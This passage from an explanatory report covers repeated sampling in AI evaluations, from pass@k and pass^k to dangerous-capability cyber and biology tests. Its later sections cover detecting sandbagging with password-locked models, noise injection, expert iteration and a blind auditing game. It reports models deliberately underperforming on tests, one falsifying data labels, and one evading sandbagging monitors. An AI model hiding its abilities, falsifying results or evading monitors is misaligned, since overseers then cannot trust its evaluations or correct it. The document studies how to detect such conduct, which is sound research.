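Using the same judge for two models doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. For a single attempt, the expected score is

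reported rate = (share of real successes flagged) × (true rate) + (share of failures flagged) × (1 − true rate)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both give harmful help on 50% of requests, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76% of the real successes and 16% of the failures, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the second, it flags 90% and 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. The second model looks less safe only because the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore ask testers to report these error rates separately for each model and each attack.

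### Attempts that are copies of each other

Repeating the same prompt at a temperature of 0 should in theory produce the same response every time, so 100 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this fault in part of their own experiment for *Depth, Not Breadth*. They had recorded 100 responses per request, but the small differences between them came only from the way the server grouped requests. The fault was hard to spot because every record was a genuine response from the model. They raised the temperature to 1 and reran the whole experiment.

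They recommend counting the different responses to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. In their corrected experiment, the typical value was between 0.97 and 1. A low value is worth investigating but isn't always a fault, since a filter that blocks every attempt may return the same refusal each time. Even when the value is high, the attempts may not be independent, because different texts can share a long identical opening, as the answers about Richard Feynman did. The design of the safeguards also matters. Zhang and colleagues found that when a safety check is itself sampled, it is sampled again on every attempt.

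Most real cases fall between perfect copies and full independence. The effective number of attempts is the number of independent attempts that would give the same chance of at least one success:

effective number = log(chance that all k attempts fail) / log(1 − p)

Suppose an agent starts a task by choosing a plan. Only one plan in ten can work, and an agent with a workable plan succeeds 10% of the time, so the probability p that an attempt succeeds is 1%. An evaluator can make 100 attempts.

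| How the evaluator spends 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| A new plan for every attempt | 63% | 100 |
| Ten plans, ten attempts with each | 49% | 67 |
| One plan, 100 attempts with it | 10% | 10.5 |

Restarting an agent from a saved midpoint takes less compute than starting again, but every restart inherits the earlier choices. Suppose an agent succeeds in 1% of fresh starts, and an evaluator restarts it 100 times from one plan. Usually p is zero for that plan, so the evaluator sees 100 failures and may conclude only that p is below 3%. The same problem arises if a model decides from the prompt alone whether to try. By contrast, an attacker who learns from each refusal can make the effective number of attempts larger than the actual number.

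Unequal difficulty, as in the earlier Beta example, can cause a similar shortfall even when the attempts are independent. The smaller Llama 3 solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average, which would give 96% coverage after ten attempts if every problem were equally hard. Iyengar reports 61%, about what three attempts would give under that assumption, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems. Starting afresh would help the agent with the bad plan, but it can't help here. Switching models may not help much either, since Gemma-7B tended to fail on the same problems as Llama (their success rates had a correlation of 0.80).

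## How many attempts should a capability test allow?

Developers test new models for dangerous abilities to find out how much harm a determined user could do with them. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), an early argument for such tests, warns that a model could pick up skills in deception, cyber attacks or weapons design that its developer didn't intend. A determined user tries again after a failure, so a test with one attempt per task can understate what that user would get from the model. But a test with 100 attempts can overstate the danger if the harm depends on getting something right the first time.

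### At least once or every time

If a model completes a task in 60% of its attempts, then in ten attempts it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.4^10) and a 0.6% chance of succeeding every time (0.6^10). Reporting only one of these figures would be misleading.

Researchers often write the chance of succeeding every time as pass^k, to distinguish it from pass@k. To estimate it from n attempts with c successes, count the groups of k attempts that contain only successes and divide by the number of all groups of that size:

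estimate of pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

If six of ten attempts succeed, 6 of the 252 possible groups of five attempts contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^5 is about 2.4%. The estimate of pass@5 is 100%, because with only four failures, every group of five includes a success.

Across a test set, pass@k at large k depends on the hard tail, while pass^k depends on the easy tail. This is because the model is likely to succeed on every one of many attempts only when p is very close to 1. In the Beta set from the earlier worked example, where the average p is one third, the model solves 73% of the cases at least once in ten attempts and 4.8% every time. With 100 attempts, the figures are 91% and 0.5%. A developer could make a model much more reliable on the easier cases without changing its pass@100 much.

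### Matching the measure to the threat

The right measure depends on whether the user can retry and whether the user can recognise a success.

| Situation | Measure |
|---|---|
| An attacker can try out each attempt safely and keep the one that works | Pass@k, with k set by the attacker's time and money |
| A novice asks for instructions and can't tell whether they are right | Accuracy of a single answer |
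| An unattended agent gets one chance | Single-attempt success rate (p) |
| An unattended agent has to complete 20 similar tasks without a failure | Pass^20 |

An agent with a 95% success rate on each task would complete all 20 tasks in the last row only 36% of the time. A test that gave it several attempts at each task and counted the best would not reveal this weakness.

Many real attacks fall between unlimited retries and a single chance, because a failed attempt may alert the victim. If each failure has a probability d of ending the attack for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is

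p / (p + (1 − p) · d)

With p = 1% and d = 5%, the attacker has only a 17% chance of succeeding before being detected, even with unlimited attempts. Without the risk of detection, 100 attempts would give a 63% chance of success, and 1,000 would make success almost certain. If the model succeeds in 60% of attempts, the same risk of detection stops the attacker only about 3% of the time. Detection therefore helps most when the model is unreliable, which is also when the choice of k affects a test result most.

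### How many attempts evaluators make

The main dangerous-capability tests of 2026 allow between five and a dozen attempts per task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives the number for several tests. Anthropic ran most of these tests on Mythos with its safeguards off, or on an earlier version trained without them, so that refusals wouldn't hide what the model can do.

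The cyber tests used five attempts. ExploitBench contains 41 known security holes in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to build an attack on each. Anthropic made five attempts per hole in each of two modes, and 222 of the 410 attempts achieved full control. In one mode, the model worked until it stopped on its own. In the other, the software prompted it to continue if it stopped early, which raised the average number of steps completed towards a full attack from 11.80 to 12.61 out of 16. Unlike a fresh attempt, continuing preserves what the model has learned, along with any mistakes it has made.

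A similar test used 50 kinds of crash in an old version of Firefox, again with five attempts each. Mythos 5.1 turned the crash into a working attack in 245 of 250 attempts, so it must have solved at least 49 of the 50 kinds at least once, and at least 45 of them every time. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 131 attempts, or 52%. Those successes could have come from anywhere between 27 and 50 kinds of crash, so its pass@5 is between 54% and 100%. The average is enough to estimate pass@5 closely when a model almost always succeeds, but when it succeeds about half the time, a reader needs the results for each task.

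In biology, Anthropic gave each model eight attempts at each of two tests from the company Dyno Therapeutics. In one, the model must learn from a set of RNA sequences with measured scores, predict the scores of other sequences and design new ones that score highly. Anthropic compares the model's average over the eight attempts with the results of 57 people. On prediction, Mythos 5.1's average was above the 90th percentile of the human scores, and one of its eight attempts beat the best person.

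Whether that best attempt should count depends on how a user could find it. A user with measured sequences can hold a few back to check which of eight sets of predictions is most accurate, so the best of eight is a fair guide to what a careful user would get. To pick the best of eight designs, a user would have to make and measure them in a laboratory, so the average is a better guide for designs, at least for users who can't afford the experiments.

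Anthropic also ran the RNA test with a longer time limit and a prompt that included eight reports from an older model's attempts, along with their scores. Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure. Users who can learn from earlier attempts may therefore do better than the formula for independent attempts predicts.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) allowed 12 runs in its hardest cyber test, a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two OpenAI models broke in on every completed run with their cyber safeguards off, and that GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). An infrastructure fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's other run.

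Twelve successes in a row put a 95% lower bound of about 78% on p. Even at that bound, two attempts would give a 95% chance of getting in, so 12 runs are enough to show what an attacker who can retry would achieve on this network. They are much weaker evidence of reliability, since a model with p = 78% would succeed ten times in a row only 8% of the time. The result also overstates how well the model would do against a defended company. As Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

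A few attempts are less informative when they all fail. The next table uses the 95% bound from the earlier section on forecasting to show how high p could still be if every attempt at a task failed. The biology tests give scores instead of a pass or fail, so for them p is the chance that an attempt beats a chosen score.

| Test | Attempts per task | Highest p after nothing but failures |
|---|---|---|
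| Firefox | 5 | 45% |
| RNA sequences | 8 | 31% |
| Zero Energy | 12 | 22% |

At any of these rates, success within 100 attempts would be almost certain. A row of failures like GPT-5.6 Sol's therefore can't show, alone, whether the model was far from breaking in or would have done so on the next try. This matters because results went from no successes with GPT-5.6 Sol to success on every attempt with its successor, GPT-6 Astra. If the older model had a 1% chance of success per attempt, a few hundred runs would probably have given some warning.

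A tester can work out the number of runs from the attacker's budget. If an attacker can afford k attempts, the tasks to worry about are those where the chance of success per attempt, p, is at least 1/k, since the attacker would then have at least a 63% chance of succeeding within the budget. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when p is 1/k, a tester needs about 3k attempts, or 299 when k is 100. Thesis9 estimates that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run on Zero Energy cost about $50 in computing. If that were typical, 300 runs would cost $15,000, which a large developer could easily afford for the handful of tests that matter most.

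Testing more tasks is no substitute for making more attempts at each. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Microsoft's rule that a benchmark needs enough prompts to allow for variation in the model's output. More prompts make the average more precise, but one attempt per prompt can't show how much retries would help, as the section on forecasting explained.

Some judgments of risk no longer rely on counting attempts. Anthropic stopped running its automated tests of AI research skill because recent models had surpassed the best human results on many of them. It now relies mainly on how the model performs in its staff's daily work. For Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, Anthropic had people work with the model on biology problems for up to 16 hours and write reports, which graders scored. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the finding that no report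 scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Participants could ask again whenever an answer looked wrong, so each report draws on many attempts that nobody counted. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews documents about such tests, objects that Anthropic hasn't made clear what score would have changed its decision. The same objection applies to any test where the developer chooses the number of attempts and the passing mark after seeing the results.

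### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR measures ability by the length of the tasks a model can do. Its original paper on time horizons (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours and its doubling time at about 3.6 months.

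The 50% is the success rate of single attempts, averaged over tasks of similar length. How far the horizon would move if it were based on pass@k or pass^k instead depends on how much p varies among those tasks. As a rough illustration, suppose that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the model, and that the odds of success are inversely proportional to length. A model with a 27-hour horizon then has even odds of success at 27 hours, 1 to 2 at 54 hours and 2 to 1 at 13.5 hours.

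| Requirement | Task length at which the chance is 50% |
|---|---|
| Success in a single attempt | 27 hours |
| At least one success in ten attempts | about 376 hours |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | about 2 hours |

Suppose instead that the model always completes the same half of the 27-hour tasks and never completes the others, with the same pattern at other lengths. All three rows would then show 27 hours, because retrying never changes the outcome. Real tasks lie between these extremes. A model with a 27-hour horizon may therefore fail when left alone with a day's work, and a user who is willing to retry may get it to complete tasks longer than 27 hours.

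Retries are also less useful on work that only an expert can grade. METR's update included tasks that call for judgment. One asked models to design new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Asking for 100 more designs might produce a good one, but somebody at METR would have to read them all to find it.

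### Tasks too hard for plain sampling

If a model completes a long task only once in 10,000 attempts, a tester can't realistically keep running the task until it succeeds. In 2024, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed two ways around this problem.

One is to divide the task into milestones. A model that completes the whole task has to pass each milestone in turn, so

chance of completing the task = p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄

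where each p is the chance of passing one of four milestones, given that the model has passed the ones before it. If each is 10%, the model completes the task once in 10,000 attempts on average, but a tester who starts the model at each milestone will see successes within a few dozen short runs.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines one of the original results, from Phuong and colleagues. For each milestone in a task, they set up the work as it should stand at that point and ran the model ten times from there. On a task called "Implement paper", both Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra failed all ten runs at all four milestones. For each milestone, they began by treating every success probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updated on the failures. They concluded with 97.5% probability that the chance of completing the whole task was below one in 2,700.

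With the same starting assumption, a tester would need about 10,000 failed complete runs to get a bound as low as the one from these 40 short runs. Ten failures at one milestone still allow a p of up to 28% there, but the starting assumptions treat the milestones as independent, so the model is unlikely to have been that unlucky at all four.

The bound covers a single attempt at the task, and Phuong and colleagues gave no guarantee for repeated attempts. If the success rate were exactly one in 2,700, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts would have about a 31% chance of succeeding at least once.

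Starting a model from prepared states can make milestone estimates inaccurate. A model that reaches the second milestone by itself has its own notes and half-finished code, and may find the next step easier or harder than it would with someone else's. It may also find a route that skips a milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* cites a test by Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that estimates from milestones can fall below the success rate on the complete task. Underestimates are the worse error in a safety test because they make a dangerous model look safe.

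Phuong and colleagues' other method is expert best-of-N, in which the model suggests N ways to continue at each step and an expert picks the best. If the model finishes the task, the tester discounts the result for the chance that the model would have made the same choices alone. With N = 5 and six steps, random choices would all match the expert's with probability (1/5)^6, or one in 15,625.

Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more than milestones did, and attributed this to the discount. The discount treats the expert's pick as the only suggestion that would have worked. If two of the five suggestions at each step would have worked, the right factor would be (2/5)^6, or about one in 244, and the estimate would be 64 times too low.

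Both methods still help show where a model gets stuck, and a model that finishes with a little expert help is probably close to finishing without it. But given these errors, a developer shouldn't use a low estimate from either method as the main evidence that a model is safe. The developer should at least check the method on easier versions of the task, where complete runs succeed often enough to be counted.

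### Does a rare success reveal an ability that was already there?

A related dispute is about what pass@k measures when k is in the hundreds or thousands. Developers train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which the model attempts problems and a program rewards the correct answers. They start with a base model, which has learned from text but has had little or no such training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) compared base models with their trained versions at many values of k. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them when k was large.

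Suppose, for example, that a base model has a 5% chance (p) of solving each problem in a test on a single attempt. Training raises p to 60% on 70% of the problems and lowers it to zero on the rest.

| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 42% |
| 10 | 40% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 100 | 99% | 70% |

Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models could already produce every line of reasoning the trained models used. On this view, RLVR makes a model more likely to use that reasoning, but the trained model sometimes fails to find solutions that the base model would have found.

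One objection is that many of the base models' successes after many attempts are lucky guesses, like those on the probability problems in the previous section. This objection is strong for mathematics tests that check only the final number, and much weaker for programs and formal proofs.

Another reply is that the finding is specific to particular training methods. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that first uses repeated sampling to find problems at the edge of a base model's ability. A teacher then gives the model guidance on those problems, and reinforcement learning makes the new reasoning more reliable. The method raised both pass@1 and pass@256 on base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. Training can therefore expand the range of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, although the gain here came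 partly from the teacher, which ordinary RLVR doesn't have.

Even a rise in pass@256 doesn't prove that training created a new ability. If the base model solves a problem on 0.1% of attempts, it has only a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. If training raises the success rate to 1%, that chance becomes 92%. Pass@256 has then risen by 69 points, even though the base model would usually have solved the problem within a few thousand attempts.

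Brown and colleagues pointed out that unlimited attempts would eventually produce any solution, so without a limit on attempts, it is meaningless to ask whether an ability is "already there". A tester can instead measure how rare the solution is. If each attempt has a 1% chance of producing it, anyone who can check the answers and pay for a few hundred attempts can probably find it. If the chance is one in a billion, the solution is of no use to anybody, even if the reasoning is "present" in some sense.

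The dispute matters to developers because it affects whether tests of a base model can warn them what the model will do after training. Yue and colleagues' results are a good reason to allow many attempts in such tests, because a model that rarely succeeds at a task may do so reliably after training. But failing every attempt doesn't prove that a model can't learn the task, and the curriculum results are a good reason not to assume so. Someone with the model's weights and examples of good solutions may be able to teach it tasks that it never completed in the developer's test.

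### How to report a result

A single pass@k value is useful only to readers whose threat model assumes k attempts. Publishing the whole curve, from one attempt up to the n attempts run on each task, is better, and publishing the number of attempts and successes for each task is best. From those counts, anyone can calculate pass@k, pass^k and the single-attempt average, and see whether two models' curves cross. Any part of the curve beyond n is a forecast, and the developer should label it as one.

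The developer should also give the cost of an attempt, because an attempt can be anything from one short reply to a day's work by an agent. Anthropic's card reports results on ExploitGym, another cyber test, with limits of two hours and six hours per attempt, and three short attempts could take as much time as one long one. If readers know the cost of an attempt, they can work out the cost of k attempts. For example, if an attempt costs $50 and p is 1%, a budget of $10,000 pays for 200 attempts, which give an 87% chance of at least one success. The developer should report the average cost of all attempts, including failed ones, not the cost of the quickest success.

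Checking costs money too. On average,

cost of the first success = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) / p

If each attempt costs $50 and has a probability p = 1% of succeeding, one success costs $5,000 on average when a program can check the results for free. If an expert has to spend $500 worth of time checking each attempt, the average rises to $55,000. The same p can therefore be a serious threat in software and a minor one in a field where someone has to test every answer by hand.

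An uncertainty range has to allow for two kinds of luck: which attempts happened to succeed, and which tasks happened to be in the test. For the average single-attempt score with m tasks and n attempts at each, the standard error (the typical size of the error) is

√[ (variance of p between tasks + average of p(1 − p) / n) / m ]

More attempts per task reduce only the part of the variance that is divided by n. For 50 tasks drawn from the Beta set, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points with one attempt per task, 4.8 with five and 4.2 with 100. After the first few attempts, only adding tasks makes the average much more precise. A tester who wants pass@100 still needs at least 100 attempts per task, or a forecast with the weaknesses described earlier. The best design therefore depends on which number will be used for the decision.

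Variation between tasks adds uncertainty to a test result only if the tasks stand for a wider class. A developer who wants to know how well a model attacks browsers in general should include that variation in the estimate of uncertainty, since another 50 crashes might have been easier or harder. If the developer wants to know whether a model can break into one particular network, there is only one task, and all the uncertainty comes from the limited number of runs.

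## Can repeated sampling expose a model that hides its abilities?

So far, we have assumed that when a model fails an attempt, it was trying to succeed. That assumption is wrong if the model is sandbagging, or holding back on purpose. Repeated sampling may still reveal the hidden ability, because the model might make a real effort on a few attempts. Whether this works depends on what determines how hard the model tries.

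### The arithmetic of a slip

Suppose a model makes a real effort on a share e of its attempts and succeeds on a share q of those. If it always fails when it holds back, the chance of success per attempt is

p = e · q

A model that could solve a task 60% of the time but makes a real effort on only 1% of attempts succeeds 0.6% of the time. The chance of seeing at least one success is 45% with 100 attempts and 95% with 500. With five to 12 attempts per task, the usual number in the tests described earlier, the chance is only 3% to 7%.

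A run of failures puts an upper limit on how often the model slips, but only if the evaluator assumes a value for q, the chance that the model succeeds when it slips. If q is 60%, 500 failures in a row rule out a slip rate above 1% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 5,000 failures in a row.

The measured success rate of 0.6% is accurate for an attacker who can only resend the same prompt. But someone might find a prompt that elicits the model's full ability, or retrain the model, or the model might stop underperforming after its release. The success rate would then be 60%, a hundred times the measured rate.

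Models that hold back don't always fail, which makes slips harder to notice. If the model succeeds at a rate w when it isn't making a real effort, then

p = e · q + (1 − e) · w

With w = 2% and the same slips as before, 500 attempts produce about 13 successes, of which only three come from real effort. To the evaluator, the model looks weak, with a success rate of 2.6%.

Running a test many times has caught related, rare misbehaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests by Apollo Research, which looks for deception and sabotage by AI models. In a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. A test with 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this. 100 runs were enough to catch an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which falsified labels in 36 of them.

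### When the prompt decides

The slip formula assumes that each attempt has its own chance of getting the model to make a real effort. If the prompt alone determines how hard the model tries, repeating a prompt that gets no effort will never reveal the hidden ability.

Suppose that a model always makes a real effort on 1% of the possible wordings of a task and never on the rest. If a real effort succeeds 60% of the time, the average success rate over all wordings is still 0.6%. But an evaluator who sends one wording 500 times has a 1% chance of seeing a success. Ten wordings with 50 attempts each give a 10% chance, and 500 wordings with one attempt each give 95%.

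Apollo's experiment shows how much a prompt can change a model's behavior. When the prompt explained how inaccurate data would harm the models' welfare, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs. The 95% upper bound on the falsification rate is therefore 0.015%, less than a tenth of the rate without the explanation.

In 2024, Teun van der Weij and colleagues prompted a model to sandbag. According to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), they told it to answer wrongly whenever the right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it then missed questions that it readily answered under other instructions. Changing the instructions recovered the ability, so the experiment is not evidence that resampling alone would have worked. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) reports that van der Weij's team could also train models to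 do badly on particular tests while keeping their general performance. The evaluator of such a model has no instruction to remove and must find a prompt that works or alter the model itself.

### Weak ability or hidden ability?

A rare success under resampling doesn't show that the model was sandbagging, because a model that is just bad at the task can also have a p of 0.6%. If attempts are independent, the probability of any record of successes and failures depends only on p, so no number of attempts at that one task can distinguish a sandbagging model from a weak one with the same p.

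OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem in monitoring: if a model did badly on a critical test, its actions alone might not show whether it lacked the ability or underperformed on purpose. The model's written reasoning sometimes shows which, but when OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, it did so without alerting monitors designed to catch sandbagging. The news site Transformer quotes OpenAI's admission that if the model sandbagged covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". It also quotes Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI and is "very worried" that Astra is underperforming on safety tasks it doesn't like, though this is a suspicion rather than a measured result.

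Comparing scores on easy and hard tasks might separate the two explanations, though this is an inference from the slip formula, not a tested method. A model that makes a real effort on 1% of attempts can't score above 1% on any task, while an honest weak model should still do well on the easiest ones. The table assumes that the weak model's odds of success are lower than those of the strong model when it tries, by the same factor on every task. The factor is chosen so that the weak model and the strong model hiding its ability get the same score on the medium task.

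| Task | Strong model, full effort | Strong model, effort on 1% of attempts | Honest weak model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy | 99.9% | 1.0% | 80% |
| Easy | 95% | 0.95% | 7.1% |
| Medium | 60% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Hard | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |

A handful of very easy tasks would be enough to tell these two models apart. The comparison has to stay within one subject, since a model may hold back on some subjects and not others. It also works only if the model fails at everything when it holds back, because a model that performs like a genuinely weaker one will show the same pattern across tasks.

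Another untested possibility is to put ten medium tasks in one prompt. If a single slip affects the whole answer, the strong model will usually get none right, but in about 1% of attempts it will get around six. The weak model's successes should be scattered across attempts. In 500 attempts, the chance of at least one answer with four or more tasks right is 99% for the strong model and about 0.01% for the weak model. However, an honest model could also produce clusters of successes, for example by occasionally finding a method that works for all ten tasks.

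Researchers have tried a third idea, which comes from psychologists' tests for patients who fake memory problems. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test should score about as well as chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that scoring well below chance takes more knowledge than guessing, because the person has to recognise the right answers to avoid them. With 100 four-option questions, random guessing gives 10 or fewer correct answers about once in 7,000 tests.

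The idea didn't work well on small language models. *Below-Chance Blindness* reports that models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer. That habit might be a sign of sandbagging, but according to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), none of the five previously proposed detection methods examined the positions of a model's answers. A very low score would still be strong evidence of hidden knowledge, but a score at or above chance doesn't rule out sandbagging.

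Asking the same question many times adds little to this kind of test. A model with a mistaken belief will give the same wrong answer every time, so 100 wrong answers to one question don't show that it is hiding an ability. That evidence has to come from many different questions.

A more general approach is to calculate how probable the model's whole sequence of choices would be if it were sandbagging and if it were incompetent, then compare the two probabilities. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) did this for a toy agent that had to pass a safety evaluation before it could continue. The comparison separated sandbagging from incompetence almost perfectly when the evaluation allowed up to 12% of responses to be extremely dangerous, but it was less reliable under stricter limits. The method needs an exact description of how an incompetent agent would behave, which nobody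 has for a language model.

### Password-locked models

To test which methods recover hidden abilities, researchers need models whose hidden abilities are already known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password, using the score with the password as the target.

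Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, training on a single correct solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, needed a few hundred examples, perhaps because a single letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. Solutions from an older model, Llama 7B, were often wrong, and training on them left many models well short of the target no matter how many solutions the team used.

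Examples from one area of mathematics also unlocked the other areas, even when each area had its own password. But examples from a subject the team had not locked did little to unlock them.

The experiment doesn't show whether sampling alone would have worked, because the team scored each model on one answer per problem at temperature 0. Resampling the locked model would probably have produced some correct answers, but the weak model it was imitating could have produced them too.

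Because their rule is so simple, these models may be easier to unlock than one that learned to sandbag on its own. In a toy experiment, models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later, though the total was still small.

### Turning rare successes into common ones

An evaluator without correct examples can train the model on its own successes. Greenblatt and colleagues tried this with a method called expert iteration. In each round, the model wrote one answer to each of 640 problems, and the evaluator kept the best 64 and trained the model on them. The next round started from the improved model.

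Suppose p is 0.6% on every problem. About four of the 640 answers are correct, so they make up 6% of the 64 that the evaluator keeps. If training raises the model's success rate to the share of correct answers in its training set, the second round starts at 6% and produces about 38 correct answers, or 60% of the 64. In the third round, the model gets about 384 problems right, and all 64 answers it trains on are correct. The success rate has risen from 0.6% to nearly 100% after 1,920 answers. Real training is slower and less regular, and Greenblatt and colleagues ran 50 rounds.

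All of this depends on finding the first few successes. If each answer has a 0.001% chance of being correct, a round of 640 answers contains a success 0.6% of the time. In the other rounds, the evaluator keeps 64 wrong answers chosen at random, and the model learns nothing useful from them. The first success therefore takes about 100,000 attempts on average, the same as with plain resampling. Training that rewards only correct answers has nothing to reinforce until sampling produces one.

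Greenblatt and colleagues' results are consistent with this. Methods of this kind recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and on explaining mistakes in code. They did worse on mathematics, where the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely solved anything. When the team locked a model to produce random tokens, it never produced a good answer for training to reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning also failed on models trained specifically to resist it, though fine-tuning on ordinary examples quickly recovered their abilities.

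A single correct solution from a person or another model can therefore be more useful than thousands of attempts by the model under test. A large improvement after one example also suggests that the model already had the ability, since one solution can't teach a weak model to program.

### Adding noise to the model

Tice and colleagues used another method to recover hidden abilities without correct examples. They added small random changes to a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. This noise should worsen the performance of a model that isn't sandbagging, but it might disrupt sandbagging before it does much damage to the underlying ability.

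The team tried about 100 strengths of noise, with five random draws of each, and calculated an improvement ratio:

improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

| Model and test | Reason for underperforming | Ratio when sandbagging | Ratio otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instructions | 10.3 | 1.03 |
| Llama 3 8B, hazardous knowledge | Instructions | 1.18 | 1.07 |
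| DeepSeek 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 5.0 | 1.00 |
| Mistral 7B, hazardous knowledge | Password lock | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Note about deployment | 1.52 | 1.08 |

The ratio for Phi-3-medium is possible only if the model scored below 10% without noise, which is less than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Its instructions were to answer incorrectly, so it may have been avoiding answers it could identify as correct. However, a model can also score that low if many of its replies aren't valid answers.

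The Mistral Large result is the most interesting because nobody told that model to do badly. Its instructions told it to do its best, but it came across a developer's note saying it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well. (*Lessons from a Chimp* describes a similar earlier experiment, in which the limit was 50% correct and the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.) Mistral Large solved 66.6% of 30 word problems without noise, and two of the noisy versions solved all 30.

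The ratio uses the best of hundreds of scores, so luck should produce some improvement, but it can't explain a perfect score here. If each problem still had a two-thirds chance of success, a noisy version would solve all 30 about once in 190,000 tries.

Noise injection is a form of repeated sampling in which each draw produces a new version of the model instead of a new answer. In three further experiments, the best score kept rising as the team increased the number of draws from one to 100, with smaller gains as the model approached its normal performance. If a model's effort depends only on the prompt, the evaluator can keep the prompt the same and vary the noise. However, the method requires access to the weights, and Tice and colleagues warn that it may work less well on harder tasks, where the noise could damage the ability being tested.

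### A blind test of the methods

In all of these experiments, the researchers knew from the start that the models were sandbagging. AISI's *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* tested whether evaluators could identify sandbagging models without being told which they were. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the input contained a hidden trigger. The other three did not sandbag, but the red team gave two of them harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. A blue team then had 160 hours of staff time to work out which models were sandbagging. In a second phase, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models.

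| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, both worse than coin tosses would do on average. In the first phase, it wrote that Cedar was the only model fit for deployment.

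Yew was a real case of the identification problem. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look larger. The blue team expected a model as large as Yew appeared to be to perform better, so it mistook Yew's weakness for sandbagging, even though it had an ordinary copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison.

Most of the first-phase errors came from changing the prompt. The blue team tried examples, instructions and Bible verses, looking for large improvements, but honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones. Some improvement was likely even if the prompts did nothing. If each score has a typical random error of 5 points, the best of 16 prompts will score about 9 points above the average prompt by luck alone. The team correctly suspected Oak of sandbagging, partly because its score improved by 8 points, so luck may have helped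 them get that answer right. AISI says the team struggled to repeat the tests often enough to be confident, because there were so many combinations of prompt, model and task.

Training was much more effective. The blue team fine-tuned models on a single correct test solution written by a stronger model, which made Cedar perform better than it did with its password. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on Oak's hacking challenges. When AISI later tried it on those challenges, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points, whereas its trigger added only 13, so the training had evidently done more than remove the sandbagging. One honest model also improved by 10 points on a set of hard science questions, so a rise in performance doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything.

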